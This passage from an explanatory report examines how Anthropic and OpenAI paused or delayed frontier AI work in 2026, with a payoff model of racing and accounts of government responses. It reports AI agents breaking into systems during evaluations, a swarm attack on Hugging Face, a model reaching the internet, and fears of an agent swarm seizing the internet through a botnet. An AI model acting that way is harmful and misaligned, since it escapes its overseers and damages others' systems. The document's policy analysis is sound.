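Anthropic's record is harder to interpret. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The company dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop on their own, careless ones will set the pace.

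That same month, however, Anthropic began holding back a model called Mythos. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports that Amodei later said the company held it back until June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In mid-August the company, unlike OpenAI, said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed that, after break-ins by its own agents, it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

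Two weeks later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His essay links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which AI company employees had appealed for a slower pace.

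Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

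On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic said it had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved to security and safety work and more than 100 others were following, while smaller-scale research continued.

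These are small delays compared with the speed of AI progress. If the length of task that AI agents can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks and 8% in two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude for self-improving AI to become extremely capable. The waits would then add

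$$6\times 14=84\text{ days}$$

at most, and less if Anthropic carried on its research with older models in the meantime. Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which over six generations would add up to between 360 and 540.

Outsiders also have to take the six-week delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already listed the delay as a business risk in the papers it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing. Lying in such papers is legally risky, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But it kept releasing products throughout, including new versions of two models ten days before it went public.

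### Acting before harm and after it

A company that stops after an accident may only be learning from harm, as a moose does after losing a calf. The objection to comparing humans with prey depends more on what people do before they are hurt.

| Action | What prompted it | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Expected risks of release | Before |
| OpenAI stops tool-using research runs, July | Hugging Face attack | After |
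| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | Mostly after |
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, 7 August | Astra's test results | Before |
| Anthropic halts evaluations and pauses training environments, disclosed 31 August | Break-ins by its own agents | After |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model reaching the internet | After |
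| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | Internal test results | Before |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and adds a 14-day wait, announced 30 November | Expected risks of faster progress | Before |

Companies can act on a forecast, even to their own disadvantage. But of the actions they took before harm occurred, only the Mythos delay began before the Hugging Face attack. The attack seems to have made companies take forecasts more seriously, much as the ozone hole made governments take more seriously a theory they had known about for years. Amodei says the attack had this effect on him. So even if no incident at Anthropic caused its six-week delay, an accident at a competitor helped persuade him that delays were necessary.

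He has another explanation for the timing. He thinks the pause people proposed in 2023 would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is plausible, since nobody could have used a model that could barely operate a browser to rehearse a defence against a swarm of hacking agents. But anyone who wants to delay a pause can make the same argument every year, because next year's models will always be more informative.

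Nobody can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have done any harm if OpenAI had released it, so the successes in the table are harder to confirm than the failures.

### Why a developer may not slow down alone

A developer can see a danger perfectly well and still have a reason to carry on. Suppose two developers each expect to earn $10 billion, and one that slows down alone would lose $4 billion of that to the other. If both race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them $50 billion. The chance falls to 6% if one slows down and 2% if both do. A developer that slows down alone can then expect

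$$10-4-(0.06\times 50)=3\text{ billion dollars}.$$

The other combinations work out as follows, in billions of dollars for the developer making the choice:

| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 5 | 11 |
| Developer slows down | 3 | 9 |

Each developer expects to earn $2 billion more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and expect $5 billion each, although they could have expected $9 billion each by slowing down together. Both already know the exact odds of danger, so further warnings would not change their decisions.

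Changing the numbers can change the result. Slowing down alone cuts the chance of disaster by four percentage points and costs $4 billion in earnings, so if a disaster would cost the developer *C* billion dollars, slowing down pays when

$$0.04C>4,\quad\text{or}\quad C>100.$$

Harm to other people counts towards *C* only if the developer cares about them or a court could make the developer pay. This is a good reason to hold companies liable for damage, though no court could collect enough from a bankrupt company to compensate for a large enough disaster.

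OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, so competition does not make doing so impossible, though it may help explain why the pauses were so short. In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Altman had told staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

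An agreement would solve the problem in the example, but it might be illegal. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually harm customers. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that competition law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. Even a weak case could deter companies, since their lawyers would want to avoid an investigation even if they expected to win. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

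Companies also need a way to check that their rivals are keeping to the agreement. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on thresholds of ability and prove that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can be calculated from the average training loss:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{\text{average loss}}.$$

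A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures and that the proposal names no one to enforce the limits and sets no penalty for breaking them.

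Outside evaluators could help with verification, and the flaws that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI suggest that such evaluators are worth having. However, the AI commentator Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei (2026) no longer thinks voluntary measures are enough, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for a US law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. Under his proposal, public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release.

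### The costs of slowing down

The people calling for a slower pace still want development to continue. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would lead to many deaths. Altman makes a similar case for continuing, citing scientific discovery, new treatments and defence against cyberattacks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

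Anthropic argues that democracies must lead China in AI because the leaders will shape the rules for it. It also argues that democracies are in a strong position because they have a large advantage in computing power. Amodei fears that a pause could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

These drawbacks are real, but they count much more against an indefinite halt than against the pauses companies have actually taken. Six weeks is short compared with a lead of several months, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The argument about China also weakens as the American lead grows, because a country that is far ahead can slow down a little and stay ahead. Zvi thinks the lead is large enough that China is not a strong objection. But slowing down doesn't help if companies don't use the time well, so OpenAI's new monitoring and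 Anthropic's 18,000 repairs are better evidence of a useful response than the length of either pause.

### What governments have done

President Trump rejected slowing down, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In November he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI). He objects that rules could destroy its potential.

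On 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could catch a problem before it does harm, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. In the invented example, a voluntary promise changes none of the figures in the table unless breaking it would damage a company's reputation enough to drive customers away.

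The Chinese response to Amodei was also hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Even so, the US and Chinese governments agreed in late September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two governments also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A warning sent after something went wrong in one country could still protect the other.

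Neither government appears to have published any result from the dialogue itself. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, for Xi's remark that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement included the military understanding. The understanding is an attempt to prevent harm before it happens, but neither side has explained how the other could check that it was complying.

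Binding rules exist, but most come from outside the US federal government. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks before they cause harm, and report serious incidents after they happen. The Commission can demand information, fine companies and order a dangerous model off the European market. It could order a model's removal based on an evaluation, before anyone is hurt, or wait until someone has been.

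Illinois has a law on auditing AI developers to find weaknesses before they cause damage. Zvi worries that audits in general may lack the power to force changes, and an audit that only confirms that a company followed its own inadequate plan would protect nobody. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans in advance and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. If such a reporting rule had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI could hardly have spent 29 days deciding whether to tell anyone.

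New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, just over a year after the governor signed it. In his September essay, Amodei estimated that a swarm capable of taking over the internet might be six to twelve months away. He may well be wrong, but if he is right, a new law that took as long to take effect as New York's would come too late, even if legislators passed it the day he published the essay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him conceding that "passing laws can take time", which is why he wants companies to set standards in the meantime.
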